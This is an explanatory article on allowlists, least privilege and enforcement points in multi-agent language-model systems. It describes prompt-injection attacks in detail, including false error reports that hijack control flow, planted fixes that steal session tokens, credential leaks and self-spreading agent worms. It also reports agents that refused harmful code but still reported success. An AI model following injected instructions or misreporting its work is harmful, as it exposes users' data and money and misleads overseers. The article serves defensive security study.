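# Allowlisting and least-privilege access control in multi-agent systems

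## What are allowlists, least privilege and multi-agent systems?

An allowlist is a list of what a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. Least privilege is the rule that each program and user should have only the permissions their task requires. Both ideas come from computer security in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers had to let many people share one machine without letting them read or damage one another's files. Developers now apply them to multi-agent systems, in which several programs built on language models exchange messages and hand each other work. An attacker who takes control of one of these programs can try to reach the rest through it, including any that handle money or private files. A fixed list of permitted components and connections, with narrow permissions for each component, limits how far the attacker can get.

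### Agents, tools and links

A language model only produces text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and the surrounding code carries it out. The action may be a call to another agent or to a tool, which is a function or service for a task such as sending mail or running code. In most multi-agent systems, one component, the orchestrator, decides which agent acts next. The orchestrator can be an agent or an ordinary program that follows a fixed sequence of steps.

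Take an invented office that runs on six agents:

- The orchestrator receives requests from staff, splits them into tasks and calls the other agents. It has no tools of its own.
- The web reader fetches pages from the public web and returns their contents.
- The mail reader opens messages in the company's inbox. It cannot send or delete any.
- The report writer reads and writes documents in a shared report folder.
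- The code runner executes programs on a company server and can read the report folder.
- The payments agent can look up the balance of the company's bank account and make transfers from it.

An employee might ask this office to pay a supplier's invoice if the prices match those on the supplier's website. The mail reader finds the invoice, the web reader fetches the price list, the code runner compares the figures, the payments agent makes the transfer and the report writer files a note. This division of work keeps each agent simple, but it also passes text from an outside website, at least in summary, towards an agent that can spend money.

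Mathematically, the office is a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. The set $V$ contains the six agents, and $E$ contains the ordered pair $(u, v)$, called a link, whenever agent $u$ may deliver messages or calls to agent $v$. The order matters because the pair (orchestrator, web reader) lets the orchestrator send a request, but the web reader can return the page's contents only if (web reader, orchestrator) is also in $E$. An allowlist of links is a list of the pairs in $E$, and a call along any other pair fails.

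Two protocols carry much of this traffic. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting an agent to its tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. According to its documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host (the application in which the agent runs) creates a separate client for each server, and each server exposes tools, data and prompt templates that the agent can use. The web reader, for example, might fetch pages through a tool on an MCP server.

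Google introduced A2A (Agent2Agent) in 2025 to connect agents to one another. An agent publishes a description of its skills, its address and the credentials it requires, and another agent reads that description and sends it a task. With A2A, the orchestrator could hand the invoice to a payments agent run by another company. Neither protocol specifies which agents should be allowed to call which, so whoever operates the system has to decide.

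Attackers usually take control of an agent through prompt injection. They place text in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line asking for payment to a new account without the price check, and the mail reader may pass that line on as though the employee had written it.

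### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard statement of how to build protection into a computer. It sets out eight design principles, of which fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and least privilege matter most for agents.

Fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, means that the system refuses a request unless an entry permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and they argue for it by considering what happens when people make mistakes. Suppose the office's administrator forgets an entry. If the list consists of permissions, the report writer cannot open a folder that it needs, somebody complains, and the administrator adds the entry. If the list consists of prohibitions, the mistake allows access that should be blocked, and nobody notices because ordinary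 work never uses that access.

Complete mediation means that the system must check authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. For the office, this rules out vetting an agent once when it joins and then accepting everything it sends.

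Checking every request is of little use unless the checking code can identify who made it. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) addresses this problem in an idealised system of processes that share nothing and communicate only by messages, which roughly resembles a multi-agent system. The underlying system attaches the sender's number to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. The sender's number does not need to be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone else send messages under it. Agents that identify one another by a name written in the body of a message lack this protection, since whoever writes the text can write any name.

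Least privilege, as formulated in 1975, is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Its main benefit is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the possible interactions among privileged programs, so there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. In the office, the web reader has no access to the bank account, so a hostile page that takes control of it cannot make a transfer directly. The page might still get the money transferred through the payments agent, which would then be a confused deputy, a component with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf.

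Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and did not claim that following them makes a system secure. A design that violates one deserves careful review, though the violation may turn out not to matter. Two of their other principles also apply to allowlists. The checking mechanism should be small enough for people to inspect line by line, and easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

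### The access matrix and two ways to store it

Lampson gave the general picture of who may do what: a table with a row for each domain and a column for each object. A domain is a context with its own set of powers, such as a user's account or, here, an agent. An object is anything that needs protection. The entry $A_{i,j}$ contains the kinds of access that domain $i$ has to object $j$. One strict way of filling in part of the table for the office would be:

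| | Public web | Inbox | Report folder | Code server | Bank account | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | | | | | | call |
| Web reader | read | | | | | |
| Mail reader | | read | | | | |
| Report writer | | | read, write | | | |
| Code runner | | | read | run | | |
| Payments agent | | | | | look up, transfer | |

An empty cell means refusal, so the table uses default deny. The last column shows an agent as an object. This follows Lampson, who also treats domains as objects and allows one domain to have "call" access to another. If the table had a column for every agent, those columns would contain the set of links $E$ from the graph. The lists of permitted links and permitted tools are therefore parts of the same table.

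Most of the cells are empty, and on a real system with thousands of files nearly all of them would be, so storing the whole table is wasteful. One solution is to store each column with its object, as an access-control list. The report folder's list would give the report writer read and write access and the code runner read access. The other solution is to split the table into rows and let each caller hold its own. Each item in a row is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. The code runner would hold one capability for reading the report folder and another for running programs on the server.

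Saltzer and Schroeder compare an access-control list to a shop clerk who checks a customer's name against a list of people with credit, and a capability to a key that opens a lock. The clerk has to search the list on every visit, but always knows who came and can end someone's credit by crossing out a name. The lock works faster, but it opens for anyone who has the key, so the system must prevent people from forging keys and control how they pass them around. It is also harder to determine afterwards who was accountable for an access, and to revoke a right once people have copies of the key.

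Most real systems combine the two. A guard at the front checks a list and issues temporary tickets, and the guards further inside check only the tickets. In current software, the lookup at the front is often done by a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates the rules.

The word "capability" has a weaker meaning in MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, before the July 2026 revision, client and server opened each connection by exchanging their "capabilities", the tools, resources and features that each supports. The term remains in Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), where the two sides use their capabilities to negotiate optional extensions. A capability in this sense describes what a component offers, but doesn't prove that a particular caller may use it.

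However a system stores the table, someone has to be able to change it, and this complicates even simple questions about safety. To answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question of whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X, one must check O'Hara's entry, then whether O'Hara can change that entry, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. Lampson's table contains a partial remedy, a "copy flag" on each permission that determines whether the holder may pass it on. Without the flag, he notes, a domain could not stop a faulty subordinate program from giving access to others. An orchestrator that lends its authority to five other agents faces much the same problem.

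### Allowlists on ordinary computers

Administrators used allowlists to control which programs could run on office computers long before there were agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines a "whitelist", the older term for an allowlist, as a list of the applications and application components authorised to be present or active on a machine. A blocklist, which traditional antivirus software uses, lists things already known to be malicious, and the system allows everything else.

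An allowlist stops any program that is not on it, including malicious programs that no one has seen before. A blocklist misses these because it can contain only what somebody has already identified, and attackers increasingly tailor malicious programs to a single target. An allowlist also stops harmless new programs that employees install, so Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlists mainly for centrally managed machines whose work stays much the same. Some products also keep a "graylist" of undecided programs and ask a user or an administrator to judge them.

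An allowlist needs a way to tell whether a program about to run is on the list. AppLocker, a Windows feature for controlling which programs users may run, can identify a program by its publisher, path or file hash (Microsoft, *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types*).

A path rule permits any file in a given folder. It needs little upkeep because a new version of a program in the same folder still runs. But the rule doesn't check what a file contains, so an attacker who can write to the folder can run anything. Sedgewick and colleagues consider path rules very weak unless strict controls limit who can add or change files in the folder.

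A publisher rule relies on the digital signature that a software company attaches to its files, which shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. Files without a signature need a different rule, or a signature from the organisation's own certificate. One publisher rule can cover a company's whole range of products, which Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* lists as an advantage. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that the organisation may want only one of those products. A rule based on the publisher alone also lets through old versions with known flaws, since their signatures are genuine. An administrator can narrow the rule to particular versions, but must then revise it when a new one comes out.

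A hash rule identifies a file by a number computed from its contents, which changes if the contents change at all. The rule therefore matches exactly one file, whatever its name or location. A security patch changes the hash, so the administrator must update the rule by hand, as Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* points out. The patched program will not run until then, and the old, vulnerable version can still run until someone deletes its hash from the list.

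Many products ease this burden with "trusted updaters", programs whose new files go onto the list automatically. This is sensible, but it raises O'Hara's question again, because anyone who controls the updater can add to the list.

AppLocker does not provide complete mediation by default, because it does not check the shared library files from which programs load much of their code. On Windows, these files are called DLLs. According to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker Rules*, checking them requires a rule for every library that any permitted program uses, and the extra checks can slow the computer down.

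Path, publisher and hash all identify a file, but they don't account for what the program does after it starts. This is tolerable for most office software, because the code largely determines the behaviour. It is a problem for interpreters, which are programs that carry out instructions from other files. Some allowlisting products can block scripts in a given language only by blocking the interpreter, so an administrator who permits the interpreter permits every script in that language. An agent resembles an interpreter that might treat any text as a script. A hostile page can change what the web reader does without changing the hash of its code and model or invalidating its signature. An allowlist for agents therefore has to cover which calls each agent may make to which tools and other agents, as well as which agents may run.

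## How does an attack move from one agent to another?

An attacker who controls one agent usually reaches others by sending them requests. An agent with more authority treats the request as ordinary work and carries it out. The attacker doesn't have to break into that agent, and every permission check along the way may return the correct answer. Security engineers encountered this problem, known as the confused deputy, decades before language models existed, and the case it was named after is still a good way to understand it.

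### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a loss at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory.

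The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and being unable to specify which one it was using for a given write. He rejects the idea of having the compiler inspect file names, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write into SYSX and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution is to replace file names with capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics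 file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass that file to the compiler as the place to write the output.

Agents have the same problem in a harder form. If the mail reader passes on the false payment instruction from the supplier's invoice, the orchestrator asks the payments agent for a transfer, and the bank confirms that the payments agent may make transfers. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each write once the system allowed it. But a language model may not separate the employee's wishes from the supplier's text at all. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

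### False error reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that hostile text can steer a whole multi-agent system. They call the attack control-flow hijacking because the attacker chooses which agents or tools the system calls next. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. All the agents were benign. A typical AutoGen system had an orchestrator and separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a file or web page, and the attacker controlled only that file or page. In the main tests, an attack counted as successful if the system ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

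Hostile web pages achieved this in 45 to 64% of trials, averaged across models, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Weighting each model's separate results equally gives somewhat higher averages, roughly 49 to 77%. With GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen setup, the attack succeeded in every trial. Running the agents in an isolated container would protect the rest of the computer, but not the data the agents need inside the container. On Crew AI, hostile files and pages also got the agents to compile a profile of the user and send it to the attacker in 3 to 65% of trials.

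The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these percentages are out of date. The mechanism is of more lasting interest because ordinary prompt injection, using three templates from earlier research, got the same systems to run the malicious program in at most 1% of trials. GPT-4o never ran the program, even when the user asked directly.

The hijacking text succeeded because it looked like an error report, with a notice that access had failed and a supposed procedure for getting it. An orchestrator uses such reports to choose its next step, and a good one responds to a failure by trying another way. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them, such as status reports and error messages. In these systems both arrive as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The file reader passed on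 the false report accurately, so the orchestrator received it from an agent it trusted. The code runner then received the resulting command from the orchestrator, its normal source of instructions.

A run of the system is a sequence of agents $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$. If agent $v_k$ reads the hostile document, the sequence up to $v_k$ is what the user wanted, and the attacker chooses the rest. Each step $(v_i, v_{i+1})$ may still be a permitted link in $E$, so a check that tests each link separately can approve every step of a hijacked run.

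The most vulnerable arrangement, AutoGen's Round-Robin mode with its 100% result, doesn't quite fit this explanation. It calls the agents in a preset order, so the attacker can't influence which agent runs next. But every agent in these systems could see part of what the others had done, and the code runner presumably acted on the false report when its turn came. A fixed order gives little protection if an agent that can run code takes part in every job and reads everyone's messages.

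A refusal by one agent did not reliably stop an attack. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce the malicious program. The file reader then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code runner ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to proceed.

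Ordinary prompt injection still works. The near-zero rate applies only to three old templates and one conspicuous goal. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection on newer models, with goals that include altering legal filings. The attacks succeeded in 9.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 running on Anthropic's agent software and in 66.2% against GPT-5.2 running on OpenAI's. Sending mail to the wrong recipient was among the most successful goals, at up to 88%. Sending mail looks much more like ordinary office work than opening a computer to remote control, which may explain part of the difference from the near-zero rate.

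### Tests on newer models

Among studies of recent models, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the hijacking study. It compares a single agent with a team of seven, giving both the same tasks, model, tools and browser so that only the division of work differs. In one test, the user asks for a purchase and tells the agents to look online for a fix if anything goes wrong. The shop's checkout fails, and a forum post planted by the attacker offers a fix that sends the user's session tokens to the attacker's website. Anyone with those tokens may be able to act as the logged-in user.

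The table gives the share of trials in which the attacker received the tokens. Each figure covers 36 trials, a third of them with security warnings added to the agents' instructions and a third with an extra planning step.

| Model | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

For three of the four models, the team did worse than the single agent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference is very large. The GPT-5.2 team did better than the single agent, but caution explains little of this result. In the logs, Malla and Siby found that 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool.

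Judging from the logs, a team can lose its model's caution when an agent loses context between requests. The file-handling agent saved the session tokens to disk and returned control to the agent that had asked for them. When it was later asked to upload the file, it no longer had the context showing that the file contained secrets. A single agent would have seen both steps. Security warnings in the instructions cut the attack's success rate to zero for the single agents on both Claude models and on GPT-5.4. Among the teams, only the one on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached zero.

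These results show that a false remedy for an error can still steer some newer models, and that a model's resistance when working alone poorly predicts its resistance in a team. They cannot show whether models have become safer since 2025. Malla and Siby built their agents on Crew AI, one of the three frameworks in the earlier study, but the task and the attacker's goal were different.

### Calls over links that the task never needed

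An attacker who has compromised one agent can reach others in four ways, aside from stealing credentials or altering tools. The attacker can use a link the system doesn't need, send a harmful request over a link it does need, send an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent, or combine two agents' permissions. An allowlist of links is most effective against the first of these.

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pajaMAS, a set of small systems the company built to demonstrate hijacking. In one of them, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page induces the web agent to call the code-running agent directly. Summarising a page does not require running code, so this task needs no allowlist entry that lets the web agent call the code runner. Without that entry, the call fails whatever the page contains.

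Another demonstration depends on a loop in which the code runner can publish web pages, and the web agent can visit them and call the code runner again. A hostile page uses this loop to get a new page published and visited. The new page leaves a stored preference that sends code from later pages to the code runner. Removing the link in either direction would break the loop. The pajaMAS systems show that such attacks are possible, but Trail of Bits does not measure how often they succeed.

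Whether an allowlist blocks this route depends on how narrow it is. The orchestrators in the 2025 experiments could reach a code-running agent because some of their users' tasks require running code. A single allowlist for the whole system would have to allow calls to that agent, so the hijacked call would go through. An allowlist written for the task of displaying a file could exclude that agent and block the call.

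The list must also include indirect connections. Suppose the office's report writer has no link to the code runner but can save text in the report folder, which the code runner reads. The folder then acts as a link that is missing from $E$. An agent's memory can also connect one request to a later one. In another pajaMAS demonstration, a page visited during one request plants a false user preference, and the web agent acts on it during a later request about birds. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies forwarded messages and shared memory as the channels through which one agent's failure can become a failure of the whole system.

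### Harmful requests over links that the task needs

An allowlist of which agents may contact each other cannot stop the false invoice, because the orchestrator has to contact the payments agent to pay any supplier. It uses the same link whether the account number is genuine or the attacker's.

Malla and Siby tested a close equivalent with passwords. Their team of agents included a credential manager, the only agent with access to the user's saved logins. An email led the team to a page on an unrelated website that imitated Amazon's login form. The shopping agent asked the credential manager to sign in, and the credential manager entered the user's real Amazon password. With GPT-5.4, a single agent gave away the password in 11% of trials, and the team did so in 69%. With the other three models, both did so in at least 92% of trials.

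Removing the link to the credential manager would stop the attack, but then no agent could log in anywhere. Instead, the system has to check what each request contains. For example, code outside the model could compare the website a password belongs to with the website requesting it, or refuse a payment to an account that no employee has approved. These checks apply least privilege to the operation and its target, and they require somebody to know in advance which targets are legitimate.

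The position of the check matters too. In one pajaMAS system, a language model screens everything that arrives from the web. The designers assumed that only web content could be malicious, so the attack avoids the check by putting hostile text in the web address that the user pastes in. Trail of Bits recommends putting such controls in the orchestration layer, where they apply to all agents, rather than relying on an agent that an attacker can mislead.

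Replies also make it harder to block attacks with an allowlist. In another attack, Malla and Siby built two hostile websites that induced a shopping agent to hand a task to a research agent, and the research agent to hand a new task back before finishing the first. The framework crashed because it could not resolve the circular request. The attack succeeded in 83% of trials with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which detected the manipulation in 92% of trials. An allowlist that names only pairs of agents would permit the loop, because the research agent needs a link back to the shopping agent to deliver its findings. A stricter list could permit replies on that link and refuse new tasks.

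### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can write a hostile instruction that also directs the agent to pass the whole text on. Each agent that obeys can then infect others, much as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. An early demonstration, Morris II, spread among simulated email assistants. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, extended the idea to agents that exchange messages directly and found that self-copying instructions worked better than ordinary ones in most of their scenarios. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks, without human action, through files that the agents store and reload.

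The most detailed measurements come from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*. They attacked OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents that keep their settings between sessions and talk to other agents through messaging services. A trial succeeded only if the target agent wrote the hostile text into its own configuration file, carried out the harmful part after a restart, and included the text in a later reply to other agents. The infected agent had up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight exchanges.

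The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Success rates for the five models ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The other three were DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, so the results don't cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Repeated attempts raised the success rate, for example from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Zhang and colleagues also followed infections through chains of up to five agents. Infections that spread through an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace travelled 4.8 steps on average, because every agent received an identical copy. When each agent had to write out the instruction itself, the average fell to 3.0. The wording became vaguer with each retelling, and a coordinator's order eventually became a suggestion from a colleague. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful command but still passed the text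 on, so blocking the damage in one agent does not necessarily protect the others.

To estimate how an outbreak would grow, Zhang and colleagues use a formula from the study of epidemics:

$$R_0 = k \times p$$

Here $k$ is the number of other agents that each agent meets per round, and $p$ is the probability that an attack succeeds. $R_0$ is the number of new infections that one infected agent causes in a round when no other agent is infected yet. If we assume five contacts per round, $R_0$ is $5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$ for MiniMax-M2.5 and $5 \times 0.40 = 2.0$ for Kimi-K2.5. The infection grows when $R_0$ is above 1.

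In this formula, an allowlist of links reduces $k$ but leaves $p$ unchanged. If each agent could reach only one other, $R_0$ would fall to 0.84 even for MiniMax-M2.5, and outbreaks would tend to die out. But the estimate assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts, which is untrue of most multi-agent systems. In the office, most agents have few links, but the orchestrator exchanges messages with all of them. An instruction that compromises the orchestrator can reach every other agent in one more step. An allowlist of links therefore slows self-copying instructions and may confine them to part of a system, but it cannot stop them from spreading over the links that remain. Denying agents write access to their own configuration would remove the place where this particular worm stores itself.

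### Permissions that combine

Sometimes no single agent has enough authority to do the harm. In the office, the code runner can read confidential reports but has no access to the public web. The web reader can contact any website but cannot open the report folder. If a report's contents get from the code runner to the web reader, the web reader can send them to an outside site, even though each agent would pass a review of its own permissions.

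Let $P(u)$ be the set of permissions that agent $u$ holds, and let $H$ be the set needed for some harmful act. Ordinary least privilege makes sure that $H$ is not contained in $P(u)$ for any single agent $u$. But two agents $u$ and $v$ that can exchange messages may still have

$$H \subseteq P(u) \cup P(v).$$

The attacker does not need to compromise both agents, because one may help by answering what looks like a normal request. The false payment requires only the payments agent's permissions, while leaking the report requires permissions from two agents.

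Trail of Bits demonstrates a similar attack using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Its web agent first picks up a hostile preference from one page and later loads medical records from another. A third page contains unfinished code, which the web agent completes using the records. The code runner then runs the code, which sends the records out. This is a single constructed example, and there is less evidence on combined permissions than on the other routes.

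An allowlist of links closes this route only if it leaves no path, direct or indirect, between the agent that holds the data and the agent that can send it out. Deleting the direct link between the code runner and the web reader is not enough, because both still exchange messages with the orchestrator. Trail of Bits proposes that a system as a whole should have no means of sending data out if it has access to untrusted content. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the office from fetching the second page of a supplier's price list after reading the first, because any request to an outside website can carry data.

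## How is an allowlist enforced when one component calls another?

Code outside the language model, called the enforcement point, has to intercept each call before it runs and compare it with the allowlist. It protects the system only if no call can reach its target by another route. It also needs to know more than who is calling, because an agent can prove its identity and still have no authority for the call it is making. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a call in terms of the people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the time and the scope, which is the set of operations and targets that an agent may use for one task.

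### One check, step by step

In pseudocode, a check might look like this:

```
check(call):
    decision = decide(call)
    record(call, decision)
    return decision

decide(call):
    caller = authenticate(call)
    target = resolve(call.target)       # name -> exact version and hash
    if caller or target is unknown:                  refuse
    entry = allowlist.find(caller, target, call.operation)
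    if there is no entry:                            refuse
    if the arguments break the entry's rules:        refuse
    if the entry has expired or its quota is spent:  refuse
    if the entry requires approval:                  ask a person
    otherwise:                                       permit
```

An error at any step should also end in a refusal, because otherwise an attacker could get calls through by crashing the check.

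The first line of `decide` identifies the caller, usually from a cryptographic credential and never from a name in the message text.

The second line replaces the target's name with a fixed identity, because someone can later publish different software under the same name. *AppLocker*'s hash rules solve this problem for files on one computer. For tools, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest that records the tool's version, its operations and their parameter types, the permissions it requests, an expiry date and the publisher's signature. The manifest is an illustration, and nobody has tested it in production.

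A tool on somebody else's server is harder to verify because the caller cannot hash code it never receives, but it can hash the tool's published description. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a weather tool whose description changes after the third call and then instructs the agent to read a configuration file and collect passwords for other services. Hashing the description again at each call would reveal that change, but it would miss a change to the tool's code that left the description unaltered.

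The lookup then applies default deny, refusing the call unless the list has an entry for that combination of caller, target and operation. If it does, the check tests the arguments, expiry date and quota. Some entries also require a person's approval. The final record covers both permitted and refused calls, and a run of refusals from one agent may be the first sign that an attacker controls it.

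Suppose the office's allowlist has this entry for its payments agent:

```
caller:      orchestrator
target:      payments agent, version 4.2, hash 9f3c...
operation:   transfer
payee:       on the approved-supplier list
amount:      more than 0 and at most 500
quota:       10 transfers a day
```

Three calls arrive while the quota still has room. Northern Paper is an approved supplier.

| Caller | Payee | Amount | Result |
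|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Northern Paper | 320 | Permitted |
| Web reader | Northern Paper | 320 | Refused because the web reader has no entry |
| Orchestrator | Northern Paper | 900 | Refused because the amount is above 500 |

The web reader's call fails at the lookup, so its amount is never checked. The call for 900 matches an entry and names an approved payee, but it fails the argument check because of its amount. A call to pay the false invoice would also fail the argument check, because the attacker's account is not on the approved list.

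The entry still permits some fraud. An approved supplier could send an inflated bill for 480, and the check would permit the payment because it has no record of what the office ordered. A hijacked orchestrator could also split the 900 into two transfers of 450. Both would pass because the quota limits the number of transfers, not their total. A cap on the day's total would stop this, but the check would then have to keep a running sum.

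Argument rules also require the payee and the amount to be in separate fields. Agents often write to each other in ordinary sentences, and "pay Northern Paper what we owe them" contains no amount to test. The office could require the orchestrator to send structured requests, or apply the rules when the payments agent calls the bank. Doing both is safer, because a check on the orchestrator's request confirms that the right agent sent it, and a check on the call to the bank covers the transfer itself, including any mistake the payments agent has introduced.

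### Rules in the prompt and hidden tools

It is much easier to write "never pay more than 500" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The model will usually comply. But Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

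$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. Comparing 900 with 500 gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is.

Guidance published in 2026 takes the same position. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote it with the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the guidance calls default deny at the point of tool invocation the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. It recommends that a policy engine evaluate every tool call, including what the call touches and what would happen if it went wrong. High-impact actions should go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. This is professional advice, not an experimental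 result. AWS sells a product that enforces such rules, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that product.

Developers can also hide a tool by leaving it out of the list they show the model. This makes the model less likely to request the tool but doesn't necessarily prevent the call. If a hostile page mentions the hidden tool by name, the model may call it anyway, and if the code that receives the call runs any installed tool, the hidden tool runs. To enforce the restriction, that code has to check the caller's permissions and refuse calls they don't allow.

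Hiding a tool is also all or nothing. The payments agent needs its transfer tool to pay suppliers, but the same tool can pay an attacker. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a defence that only removed whole tools before each task with one that also had rules about the tools' arguments. Removing tools alone let through more attacks and interfered more with legitimate work.

A blocklist of shell commands is especially easy to evade because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment to see which ones worked. Depending on the kind of bypass, they could defeat between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists.

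### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent is a system for writing and enforcing rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, permits or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum number, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. The check involves no language model. For a tool $t$ with arguments $v$, let $A_t$ be the rules that allow the tool and $F_t$ the rules that forbid it. Then

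$$\text{permit}(t, v) \iff \big(\forall R \in F_t : \neg R(v)\big) \wedge \big(\exists R \in A_t : R(v)\big),$$

where $R(v)$ means that the arguments satisfy the conditions of rule $R$. A single matching prohibition blocks the call, and a call that matches no rule fails by default.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack. The rules allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and to send Slack messages only to that user. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the agent obeys by calling the mail-sending tool. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows that tool, and the agent then posts the summary.

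Each Progent rule can specify whether to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message after a refusal. By default, Progent returns a message telling the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps when the agent has made an honest mistake, but it also encourages an agent under an attacker's influence to look for another way to carry out the attack, much as the false error reports did in the hijacking experiments. The other tools and arguments therefore need checks too.

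Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and ASB (ten other kinds of agent). In both, hostile text reaches the agent through the results of its tool calls. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the rules for each task. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, the rates were 1.0% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent.

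These tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. When a person instead reviewed the rules and each request, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Rules about names can't help much against such tools, which is another reason to resolve a tool to a fixed identity.

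GPT-4o is an old model, so its 39.9% attack success rate without Progent is weak evidence about current systems. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks by itself, Progent still lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The evidence for multi-agent systems is weaker. Shi and colleagues built a team in AutoGen with a coordinator and six specialists, and report that Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But they applied one set of rules to the whole team. Progent checked the team's calls to outside tools and did not restrict which agent could call which. They also propose separate rules for each agent, but did not use them in this test. The result is good evidence that rules on tool arguments limit what a team can do to the outside world, but it does not show how well an allowlist of links between agents would have worked inside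 the team.

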